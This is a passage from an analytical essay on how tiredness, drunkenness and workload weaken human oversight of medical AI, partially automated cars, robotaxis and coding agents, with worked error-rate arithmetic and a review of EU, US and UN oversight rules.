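That explanation fits a falling catch rate, since a prompt is useless if the doctor ignores it. But the evidence that AI changed the pattern over the day is weaker than the ten-point drop makes it look. Given the uncertainty in all four rates, chance would produce a contrast this large about 6% of the time. Late in the day, doctors also did about as well with AI as without it, so they seem to have lost the benefit of AI but not to have done worse because of it.

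The Montreal doctors had no decline for AI to offset, and they aren't unusual. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* found that detection stayed steady even in evening sessions, though it describes earlier studies that disagreed about whether detection falls during the day. In *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, AI raised detection for two doctors in both the morning and the afternoon, but not significantly. A hospital that wants AI to protect patients from tired doctors should first check whether its own doctors get worse as the day goes on.

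Colonoscopy is also a favorable case for AI. The doctor still steers the camera and looks at the screen, so she can find a polyp that the AI missed. The engineer who hands over a whole change has no version of her own to compare with the agent's, so the break-even condition describes her situation better than the doctor's.

### When help creates the task

The condition also assumes that the task would be done either way. Without the agent, the engineer might have gone home, written nothing and made no errors that night.

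Let a be the share of delegated tasks that would not have happened without the AI. Delegation then reduces the total number of errors only when

e × (1 − c) < (1 − a) × h

Handing over reduces total errors only if the share of extra tasks is smaller than the proportional cut in errors per task. With the agent that errs on 5% of tasks, the engineer leaves errors in 3% instead of 8%, a cut of 62.5%. If more than 62.5% of the changes she delegates at night are ones she would otherwise have left undone, her customers will see more errors in total.

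More errors can be acceptable when the extra work is valuable. A doctor who accepts one more case late in the day may miss something, but the patient might otherwise have waited for weeks. It is much harder to justify an extra trip by a drunk driver who could have slept on a friend's sofa. If partial automation made each drunk drive 20% less likely to end in a crash, there would still be more crashes overall if the number of drunk drives rose by more than 25%. No study here measures either figure.

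Tesla's messages suggesting Full Self-Driving to drowsy drivers have the same problem. The system might make the next twenty miles safer than driving by hand, but a driver who would otherwise have stopped at a motel is still on the road.

Partial automation seems to lead some people to drive more. *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles* surveyed 940 users in California, including 628 with Tesla Autopilot. Of the Autopilot users, 36% reported more long-distance travel. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many of the extra miles they drove while tired.

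Surveys suggest that many people would like an automated car to drive them when they have been drinking. In *Intention to use a fully automated car*, almost 71% of 421 drivers said they would be interested in using full automation while impaired, for example by alcohol. In a survey of 1,334 Australian adults reported by Curtin University, about half said they were likely to use an autonomous vehicle after drinking, and more than a third said they would be likely to drink more if they had one to take them home.

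People in both surveys were imagining a car that does all the driving, so wanting to use it after drinking is reasonable. The danger is that they may treat a Level 2 system as if it were that car. The surveys also recorded intentions, and people may act differently once they have been drinking and need to get home.

Ride-hailing offers evidence of what people do. In *Do ridesharing services increase alcohol consumption?*, Teltser and Burgdorf (2021) used differences in when and where UberX operated in the United States and found that its presence was associated with 3.6% more drinks per drinking day. This small average increase is compatible with the Australian answers, because if a third of drinkers each had about 11% more, the average would rise by roughly this much.

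More drinking doesn't necessarily lead to more drunk driving, because people who drink more may also get a ride home. PropertyCasualty360 (2019) reports that impaired-driving convictions in Georgia fell by 34% between 2012 and 2017, when Uber and Lyft arrived in Atlanta. It also describes University of Chicago research that found more traffic deaths after ride-hailing services began. Both could be true if fewer people drove drunk but more cars were on the road. The fall in convictions could also have other causes, such as changes in policing.

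### A drunk passenger instead of a drunk supervisor

Nobody in a robotaxi, a driverless Level 4 taxi, has to catch its errors, so a rider is safer in one than driving herself if it crashes less often than she would. The drunker she is, the more likely this is. If people choose robotaxis mainly when they are unfit to drive, the service is more useful.

The size of that benefit depends on which drivers the robotaxis replace. In the earlier invented rates, sober drivers crash once in 10,000 trips and drunk ones once in 1,000. If robotaxis crash once in 20,000 trips, then 10,000 robotaxi trips that all replace sober drives prevent half a crash on average. If a tenth of those trips replace drunk drives instead, the 10,000 trips prevent 1.4 crashes on average.

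Robotaxis do much of their driving at dangerous hours. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends, human crash rates were 2.7 to 6.2 times the overall average, depending on the city and the severity of the crash. After the researchers adjusted the human figures to match where and when Waymo drove, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

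Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts the difference at 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The company also reports that its fleet does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do.

Waymo did this research on its own cars, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result with older data. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

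These findings make it very likely that a drunk person is safer in one of these cars than at the wheel. They don't show how many people rode in one instead of driving drunk, and nobody seems to have published a study of whether robotaxis reduce drunk driving. If someone leaving a bar at 2 a.m. would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver, a comparison with the average driver at that hour greatly overstates how many crashes the robotaxi prevented, and if she would have driven drunk, the comparison understates it.

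Extra trips are also less of a problem for robotaxis. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so it would increase the total number of these crashes only if more than about 82% of its miles were ones nobody would otherwise have driven, assuming the miles it replaced carried the average risk. Far fewer extra trips would cancel a 20% reduction from partial automation. Robotaxis could still lead people to drink more, which would harm their health.

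Robotaxis could prevent a large but limited share of fatal crashes by replacing drunk driving. MATR's *Waymo Study Shows Removing Drunk Drivers Cuts Fatal Crashes Significantly* (2026) summarizes a Waymo model of 2023 crashes in the 50 most populous US urban areas, made with support from Mothers Against Drunk Driving. In the model, removing impaired drivers lowers fatal crash rates by 23% on average, with reductions ranging from 13% in Minneapolis to 31% in Houston. Every impaired driver would have to leave the car at home to reach those figures, and today's fleets are far from able to make that happen.

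Citywide totals can't yet show whether robotaxis are making progress toward that. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. It calls this a 2.6% increase, but the counts give 0.4%. Suppose robotaxis had replaced 2% of the city's driving and cut injuries on those miles by 80%. The total would have fallen by only about 46, and chance can easily move a yearly count that size by 50 or more. A small rise or fall in the city's total is therefore weak evidence about whether robotaxis reduce injuries.

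A robotaxi rider doesn't have to do anything during the trip, but she has to choose the robotaxi first. After four drinks, with her own car parked outside and needed for work in the morning, she may decide that she is fine to drive, or that her car's Level 2 system will keep her safe. Taking the robotaxi may still carry legal risk even though it drives itself, since Gazetteer SF reports warnings from legal experts that drunk passengers could face liability.

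## Which oversight schemes assume an alert person, and how do they fail?

A robotaxi doesn't need its passenger to supervise it, but most automated systems come with a rule that someone must. Whoever writes the rule can require a check on the supervisor's state, assume she is fit, or ignore the question.

### The EU's duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known rule of this kind, doesn't apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed it along with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

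The European Commission's *Article 14* requires AI systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't mention tiredness or workload. According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the organization using the system must choose overseers with "competence, training and authority". An engineer approving four hundred lines of code at ten at night can have all three and may still be too tired to review the code properly.

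A regulator could still interpret Article 14 as covering the overseer's state, because oversight measures must suit the system's "context of use". If a hospital runs a system overnight, tired staff are part of that context. But the only human weakness the article names is automation bias, and its remedy is to make overseers aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since even training and instructions don't prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The missing standards could fill this gap by requiring tests on overseers at the end of a shift. There is still time to add this requirement, because only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

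### Medical AI and the licensed reader

US regulators often clear medical AI on the understanding that a clinician will review its output. MammoScreen 4 marks suspicious areas on a mammogram while a radiologist reads it. Its clearance, as summarized by the consultancy Innolitics, includes the warning that "patient management decisions should not be made solely based on the analysis". Another clearance in the Innolitics database, for software that looks for signs of infection on dental X-rays, restricts its use to "professionally trained and licensed dentists". These conditions assume that the reader is fit to do the review, since a license shows only that she once learned to read X-rays, not how well she reads them after a night on call.

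The US rule for software that moves urgent scans up the queue relies on the radiologist in a different way. The software works alongside ordinary care, which "remains the default option for all cases", according to the rule text reproduced by Innolitics. A scan that the software fails to flag stays in the queue, so a person will still read it. How well this safeguard works depends on how much attention the radiologist gives to unflagged scans. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists read faster when they could see that AI had found nothing abnormal.

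The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does consider time pressure when deciding which software for clinicians to regulate as a medical device. One condition for exemption in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software for time-critical decisions may fail that condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The training provider CITI Program says the agency's reason is that clinicians lack the time for such a review.

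That is a sensible view of what a rushed doctor can do, though Covington notes that the agency hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. It also applies beyond the exemption, since a doctor who has no time to review a recommendation in an emergency still won't have time if a label warns her not to rely on it alone.

### Cars that look at the driver

SAE International's *SAE J3016 visual chart* (2021) tells the driver of a Level 2 car, "You must constantly supervise these support features", and the driver of a Level 3 car, "When the feature requests, you must drive". Both instructions assume the driver can comply. SAE only defines the roles, so carmakers and regulators have to check whether the driver can.

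UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, does require a check that the driver is available. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways at up to 130 km/h and hand back control when they reach their limits. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, using the controls or deliberately moving her head. The system can't switch on until she passes, so the car checks her availability when she hands over the driving as well as afterwards.

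A driver could fall asleep just after passing. The car might take 30 seconds to notice and warn her for another 15 before asking her to take over. It must then normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. At top speed, it would have traveled about two kilometers by then. The car would still be driving during this time, so the greater danger may be that she wakes up and takes over before she understands the traffic around her, a risk the German insurers' experiment also pointed to.

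The UN's rule for Level 2 systems is weaker at the moment the driver turns the system on. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) lets the system start if it can monitor the driver, even if she isn't paying attention. Once the system is on and the car is moving faster than 10 km/h, it must prompt her to look at the road after she has looked away for five seconds. At 75 mph, a car covers about 550 feet in that time. Looking back for as little as a fifth of a second can count as paying attention again, though carmakers must also deal with drivers who keep glancing away. They also need a way to detect disengagement when a driver has done nothing for a long time, such as a check for drowsiness.

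According to the Level 2 regulation, its monitoring is "not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A camera can detect where a driver is looking but not whether she has taken in what is there. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford rated its drunk driver as attentive, though the car didn't have to meet this rule. The lane-keeping rule has a similar weakness because it relies on signs such as blinking and head movement, which drunk people also show. Both rules rely mainly on signs that would reveal a sleeping driver more readily than a drunk one.

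### Can people do what the rules ask?

Green (2021) makes the most thorough case against these schemes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. In research he cites, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. When American judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm would release. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

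Green thinks the oversight task itself is the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. He also argues that promising human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt.

Some of the guidance he reviewed treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This is a poor test of oversight. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and an overseer overrides it in 100 cases chosen at random. On average she corrects five errors and overturns 95 correct decisions, yet she could pass the test because she disagrees regularly.

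If Green is right that even rested overseers catch few errors, strain matters less. Suppose the engineer delegates in the same pattern as before, but catches 20% of errors when alert and 10% under strain. Clustering would then lower the overall catch rate by only three percentage points, compared with 15 in the original example. But the evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Dell'Acqua's recruiters caught roughly half the errors of an AI that was right 85% of the time.

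The best reply to Green is that a duty to oversee can force organizations to make oversight possible. To get automated lane keeping approved, a carmaker must build a car that checks the driver before taking over and stops if the driver doesn't respond. A hospital with a similar duty might have to put a second radiologist on the night shift. Green agrees that better design can bring some improvement, such as asking people for their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that design or training can fully solve the problem, and adds that even perfect oversight wouldn't justify an algorithm that violates people's rights.

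The reply is convincing only where someone can check that an organization has met its duty. An inspector can test whether a car warns an unavailable driver within 30 seconds. But Article 14 requires effective oversight without giving a number, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with such a requirement. Green's own proposal would make a duty to oversee much stronger. He wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

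### Why tests flatter the overseer

Evidence about human oversight can mislead if it comes from people when they are alert. Volunteers usually take part at a convenient time, and most experiments are short. Anthropic's testers blocked the planted command less often later in a session, so a shorter test would have made them look more careful.

Researchers also exclude some of the weakest overseers from their results. Dell'Acqua, for example, left out recruiters who failed an attention check. That is reasonable in a study of how an AI's accuracy affects people's effort, but an employer has to count the errors of inattentive staff too.

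Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, has the same problem. Some experiments test whether people can judge the work of an AI that knows more than they do, often with help from another AI. The judges are usually volunteers or paid participants in short sessions, and researchers seldom report how well the judges slept. A company using the same method around the clock would have reviewers who were tired or had hundreds of answers waiting.

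Testing only rested people could lead researchers to prefer the wrong method. Suppose rested people catch 85% of errors after reading a long debate between two AIs, and 75% with a one-line warning. If tired people skim the debate and catch only 50%, but still catch 70% with the warning, then the warning catches more errors overall once people do more than a third of their reviewing while tired. These figures are invented, but a test on rested people alone couldn't rule out such a drop.

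Laboratory results can also be too pessimistic. A volunteer with nothing at stake may check less carefully than a doctor who knows the patient, and the Berlin students checked more after a night awake. Cutting every laboratory result by a standard amount would therefore be a poor correction.

### Weighting the test by state

An organization can correct its estimate by measuring the catch rate in each state, finding out how delegated tasks divide among those states, and weighting accordingly. If *s* is the share of delegated tasks that arise in a state and *c* is the catch rate there,

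catch rate on delegated tasks = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + …

This gives the same answer as the covariance formula, using figures a hospital could collect. Suppose the hospital lets its radiologists choose which scans to have AI read first, and plants errors in the AI's results at different hours. The figures in the table are invented.

| Radiologist's state | Catch rate | Share of all scans | Share of scans delegated to AI |
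|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, daytime | 88% | 60% | 40% |
| End of a long shift | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Overnight | 55% | 15% | 35% |
| Weighted average | | 80% | 73% |

A daytime test would have given 88%. Testing at all hours but weighting the results by the whole workload would have given 80%, which is still too high because radiologists delegate more at night. With 50 planted errors in each state, the estimate of 73% would be uncertain by about seven points either way. That is precise enough to show the daytime figure is too high, but not to distinguish 73% from 80%.

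The calculation assumes that, within each state, radiologists who delegate check as well as those who don't. But those who delegate most overnight may also check least. Planting the errors only in delegated scans, after a typical stretch of using the system, avoids this problem and also captures any effect of using the system. If the AI errs more often on the scans it gets at night, the weights should be each state's share of the AI's errors instead of its share of the scans.

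Some states, such as drunkenness at the wheel, are hard to test. If drunk drivers accounted for 5% of a system's use, their catch rate could change the overall rate by at most five percentage points. But their rate matters much more to anyone who wants to know how safe those drives are.

### Two tired reviewers

Organizations often add a second reviewer when one seems unreliable. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires this for remote biometric identification: at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article has no rule against both people being at the end of the same shift.

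Suppose half of delegated tasks arise when reviewers are alert and miss 10% of errors, and half when they are strained and miss 60%. A single reviewer misses 35% on average. If two reviewers are strained at the same times but otherwise err independently, 18.5% of errors get past both. Multiplying 35% by itself gives about 12%, which is too low because it ignores the shared strain. Using the 20% average for all the engineer's tasks gives only 4%.

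Two reviewers miss more errors if they are always alert or strained at the same time than if their states are independent. If each misses 10% of errors when alert and 60% when strained, both miss 1% when alert and 36% when strained. With errors split evenly between the two states, they miss 18.5% overall, nearly all of it under strain. Adding the second reviewer cuts the miss rate by 90% when both are alert and the rate is already low, but by only 40% when both are strained.

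A single reviewer who was always rested would miss 10%, fewer than the pair. Even three reviewers who were all tired or rested at the same times would miss almost 11%. Adding a rested second reviewer to the original one would cut misses to 3.5%, so the most important factor is whether both reviewers are tired at the same time.

These figures also assume that two people in the same state miss errors independently. But some errors are hard for everyone to spot, and a reviewer may relax if she knows a colleague has already approved the work or will look at it next. Either would make the second reviewer less useful.

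### Who takes the blame

Organizations sometimes blame the overseer for failing at a job that nobody could have done well. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

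Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but told a television program that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a sloppy investigation. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline.

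At that error rate, even a good overseer would act mostly on false matches. Suppose officers rejected 90% of false matches and accepted every true one. Of 1,000 matches, 960 would be false, and the officers would accept 96 of those along with the 40 true ones, so about 70% of the matches they acted on would be wrong. As Green says, the detective could still have done a better job. But the people who chose the system knew more about its error rate, and had more power over it, than the detective did.

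Strain makes it harder to divide the blame, because people are sometimes responsible for their own condition. A driver who gets drunk and then relies on a Level 2 system has made a dangerous choice that a nurse on a compulsory double shift has not. The carmaker is also to blame if it could foresee that drunk people would use the system and did little to stop them. The UN's Level 2 regulation warns that the better a system gets, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less, and it also states that "the responsibility remains with the driver".

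Testing how well people catch errors at different levels of alertness would make some of these judgments fairer. If the engineer's employer knew that its staff caught only 40% of planted errors late in the evening, it could hardly discipline her for missing the refund bug, since most of her colleagues would probably have missed it too. But the result would also be evidence that the employer knew about the risk and kept the rule anyway. A company worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer not to run the test unless a regulator requires it.

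## Which measures help, and what do they cost?

Suppose the employer runs the test anyway and finds that its engineers catch only 40% of planted errors late in the evening. It could try to detect who is tired, stop tired people from delegating, help them check, give the checking to someone who is rested, or arrange the work so that a missed error does little damage. Most of the evidence on these options comes from research on driving.

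### What a camera can detect

The Fords in the two BlueCruise crashes had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's eyes and head. The car warned drivers who looked away from the road for five straight seconds. But the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road restarted the countdown, and in San Antonio glances of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds were enough. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 1.6 seconds and back for 0.4 could have her eyes off the road 80% of the time and never get a warning.

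Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test program, sets stricter requirements for its top ratings. Cars must warn the driver after she looks away from the road for three seconds, and also when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. The count resets only when she looks at the road for two seconds. The driver in the example would get a warning after about 12 seconds, or a quarter of a mile at 75 mph. Under these rules, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and back for two would never get a warning, even though her eyes would be off the road 59% of the time.

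Ford's camera also failed to detect phone use in an NTSB test. A man sat in a Mach-E and held a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whenever he looked at it, the car recorded him as looking through the windshield, because the camera couldn't detect anything between him and the windshield. Euro NCAP now requires cars to detect phones in that position, and the IIHS tests Level 2 cars with a phone-shaped object. In its first ratings of Level 2 safeguards, in March 2024, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor.

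The EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The US has no such rule, but in April 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can detect whether a driver is looking at the road or a phone.

A car that passes these tests detects when drivers look away, but its warnings may not change their behavior. In one study of Level 2 cars that required hands on the wheel, drivers received an initial warning to put their hands back every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Given how often this happened, some drivers may have been waiting for the warning before they touched the wheel.

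Offices have no equivalent, and few employees would welcome one. A software company could instead ask engineers how sleepy they are before they approve a change. The service members in the sonar study knew they were sleepy but had become worse at judging whether they were right. People may therefore answer "How sleepy are you?" more accurately than "Are you fit to check this?" They will be less honest if admitting tiredness holds up their work.

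### The overdue alcohol rule

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The technology must be passive, so drivers wouldn't have to blow into a tube. Dingell and Lujan (2025), two members of Congress, reminded the agency in a letter that the final rule was due on November 15, 2024. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) says that no car in production can passively detect whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Most driver cameras look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness instead. The agency gives no date for a rule.

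NHTSA worries that drunk-driving detectors would stop sober people. It says that even a detector with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year, but its own figures imply more. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, so a detector that misjudged one sober trip in a thousand would wrongly flag about 227 million trips, or roughly one for each licensed driver. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020. Even if the detector caught all of those, nearly two-thirds of the drivers it flagged would be sober. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it could misjudge only about one sober trip in 16,000.

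The potential benefit is also large. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an IIHS estimate that the law will save more than 10,000 lives a year once it takes full effect. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the limit, so to reach that estimate the technology would have to prevent about four in five of them. That would require a detector that rarely fails and many years for new cars to replace old ones.

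Congress may not wait that long. The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* reports that the House rejected an attempt to block the rule's funding in January 2026. But in June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), though a committee vote doesn't change the law. In the spring, Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026) each proposed repealing the requirement. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) notes that NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule as of late October.

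Opponents also object on privacy grounds. Representative Michael Cloud, who sponsored the funding ban, called the technology "a surveillance system" (Moran, 2026, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). MADD replies that the law doesn't authorize tracking, remote shutdown or sharing driver data. A detector could also work without storing anything, since it only has to control whether the car can move.

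### When refusing to engage backfires

Courts already order many convicted drunk drivers to use an ignition interlock, which keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. NHTSA considers these devices proven for that group. A 2011 review led by Randy Elder found that drivers with an interlock were typically about two-thirds less likely to be arrested again for drunk driving, but that the benefit disappeared once the device was removed. This is strong evidence for a lockout, but an interlock prevents the whole trip, whereas a drowsy driver locked out of a Level 2 system can still drive home by hand.

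Whether such a refusal makes him safer depends on what he does next. Let *a* be his chance of crashing with the automation on, *m* his chance of crashing if he drives by hand, and *r* the probability that he drives on after the refusal. Refusing reduces crashes if

r × m < a

If the automation halves a driver's risk, withholding it helps only if he is more likely to stop than to drive on. If it doesn't change his risk, withholding it helps as long as there is any chance that he stops.

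No one knows how partial automation changes a drowsy driver's risk. The NTSB cites an IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW models, covering drivers in general, in which cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. But those cars date from 2013 to 2019, and drowsy drivers may benefit more than the average driver.

The car could also help a drowsy driver stop by directing him to the next exit and keeping its emergency braking and lane keeping on until he gets there. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to study how such features could reduce the danger once a car detects impairment. Tesla's messages to drowsy drivers suggest Full Self-Driving without directing them to stop.

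If the driver no longer responds, the car has to stop by itself. NHTSA warns that stopping in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. In the BlueCruise crashes, for example, both Fords hit cars that were standing in a lane. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer but requires a more capable system. Detecting drunkenness before the car moves is much simpler, because keeping the car parked is probably enough.

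A lockout on a coding agent could backfire in the same way. The tired engineer in the earlier example left fewer errors when she delegated to the more reliable agent than when she wrote the code herself. If her employer switched the agent off at ten at night and she kept working, she would have to write the code herself and would probably leave more errors. The employer would do better to let her use the agent but block her from releasing the code at that hour.

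### Practice with failures

Many companies respond to poor oversight with training. *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026) reports that formal instruction gives drivers a better understanding of partial automation than trial and error does. But it is not known whether drivers would take the training, even if the car offered it. Better understanding may not be enough either, since the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the BlueCruise crashes or in the earlier Level 2 crashes it investigated. Drivers may know that the system can fail and still stop watching the road after many uneventful miles.

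Letting people experience failures may work better than describing failures to them. In 2008, Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey reported an experiment with a process-control simulator in which some participants experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid more thoroughly than the others did, but still less thoroughly than they should have.

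In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included this training. They then diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got unaltered advice. Because every doctor took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

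Employers can also keep reviewers in practice during ordinary work. Airport scanners sometimes insert a fake weapon into the image of a real bag, partly because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. For the same reason, reviewers may miss a larger share of an AI's errors as it improves and makes fewer of them.

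If a company planted harmless errors in an agent's code, reviewers would see errors more often, and the company would learn what share of them its staff catch. But reviewers would spend time on errors that don't matter, and the company would have to remove every planted error before release. A reviewer might also mistake a real error for a test. None of these experiments addressed whether this kind of practice still works on someone who is exhausted.

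### Giving the person something to do

Some carmakers keep drivers involved by reducing the force needed to override the automation, so that drivers can steer a little without switching it off. The car then holds the center of its lane less precisely, and drivers can feel this, which discourages them from relying on the system. The NTSB cites a 2024 paper by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura for the finding that this shared steering improves engagement. The NTSB considers such designs a stronger approach than warnings, because telling drivers to pay attention has had limited effect.

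The benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise also allowed shared steering, but both drivers who crashed were using its hands-free mode and weren't steering. Having hands on the wheel doesn't guarantee alertness, since the people who grew sleepy while supervising a simulated self-driving car were touching the wheel throughout. To stay alert, the driver probably has to steer, which gives a tired person less of the relief she wanted. She may then use the system less, or buy a car that requires less of her. The market seems to be moving toward such cars. According to research the NTSB cites, newer systems that steer for longer without interruption led drivers to do more things unrelated to driving than older systems from the same manufacturer did.

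People who review AI advice can stay involved by giving their own answer first. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with designs that only explained the suggestion. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this error.

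Giving your own answer first can also make you ignore good advice. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. When the radiologists had to record provisional findings first, they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have become attached to their first answers.

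If someone delegates because she is tired, this remedy brings back the work she was trying to avoid. An engineer who had to write her own version of the billing change before seeing the agent's would have no reason to use the agent. But she could do a small part of that work by calculating three sample refunds by hand before the agent starts, including one that ends in half a cent. Comparing her answers with the agent's would have exposed the rounding error, even if she read none of the code.

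### Letting someone rested check

Aviation regulates tiredness mostly without measuring it. Under US rules for passenger airlines, a pilot in an ordinary two-pilot crew can be on duty for only nine hours if they start just after midnight, but for 14 if they start in mid-morning and make one or two flights. Pilots must also declare themselves fit before each flight, and an airline can't let them fly if they report being too tired. Another rule forbids flying within eight hours of drinking alcohol.

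Such limits are crude, because someone can start a shift exhausted after a night with a sick child. They are also expensive. The Federal Aviation Administration exempted cargo airlines from the duty limits because it judged the costs would outweigh the benefits. But a company could apply the same principle cheaply by limiting approvals instead of work. For example, engineers could write code at any hour but not approve a permanent change after ten hours at work.

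A hold until morning needn't cover every change. Suppose the engineer delegates 100 changes in the evening, ten of which nobody could undo. With the more reliable agent, she leaves errors in 3% of changes if she checks them that night and 0.5% if she checks them the next morning. If an error does 20 times as much harm when nobody can undo it, holding just those ten changes would prevent 57% of the expected harm. Holding all 100 would prevent 83%, but would delay ten times as many changes.

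Some checks can't wait until morning, so someone on another shift has to do them. A rested second reviewer helps far more than another tired one, but only if she has enough time and knows enough about the work.

Trials of doctors' shifts suggest that shortening them may not reduce errors if doctors have less time for each patient. In a 2004 trial led by Christopher Landrigan, interns in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one with shorter shifts. But in a larger trial in six children's intensive care units, which Landrigan and colleagues reported in 2020, doctors made more serious errors on the schedule without 24-hour shifts, at 97 per thousand patient-days compared with 79. Doctors on that schedule also looked after more patients each, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for this,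 the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors.

Hospitals may therefore have made doctors less tired but overloaded them with work. A software company would make the same mistake if it sent every late-night change to the one engineer who starts at six in the morning. To move those reviews to the morning, it would also have to pay for more reviewing time.

The new reviewer also has to learn what the first person knew. Medical errors fell by 23% at nine hospitals after a program called I-PASS taught doctors there a standard way to hand over patients. The researchers compared periods before and after the program, so other changes could have contributed. An engineer could leave a similar short note on what she asked the agent to do, which parts she read and where she stopped. Noting where she stopped is especially useful, because a colleague who sees "I read the first hundred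 lines" knows where to begin.

### Making a missed error matter less

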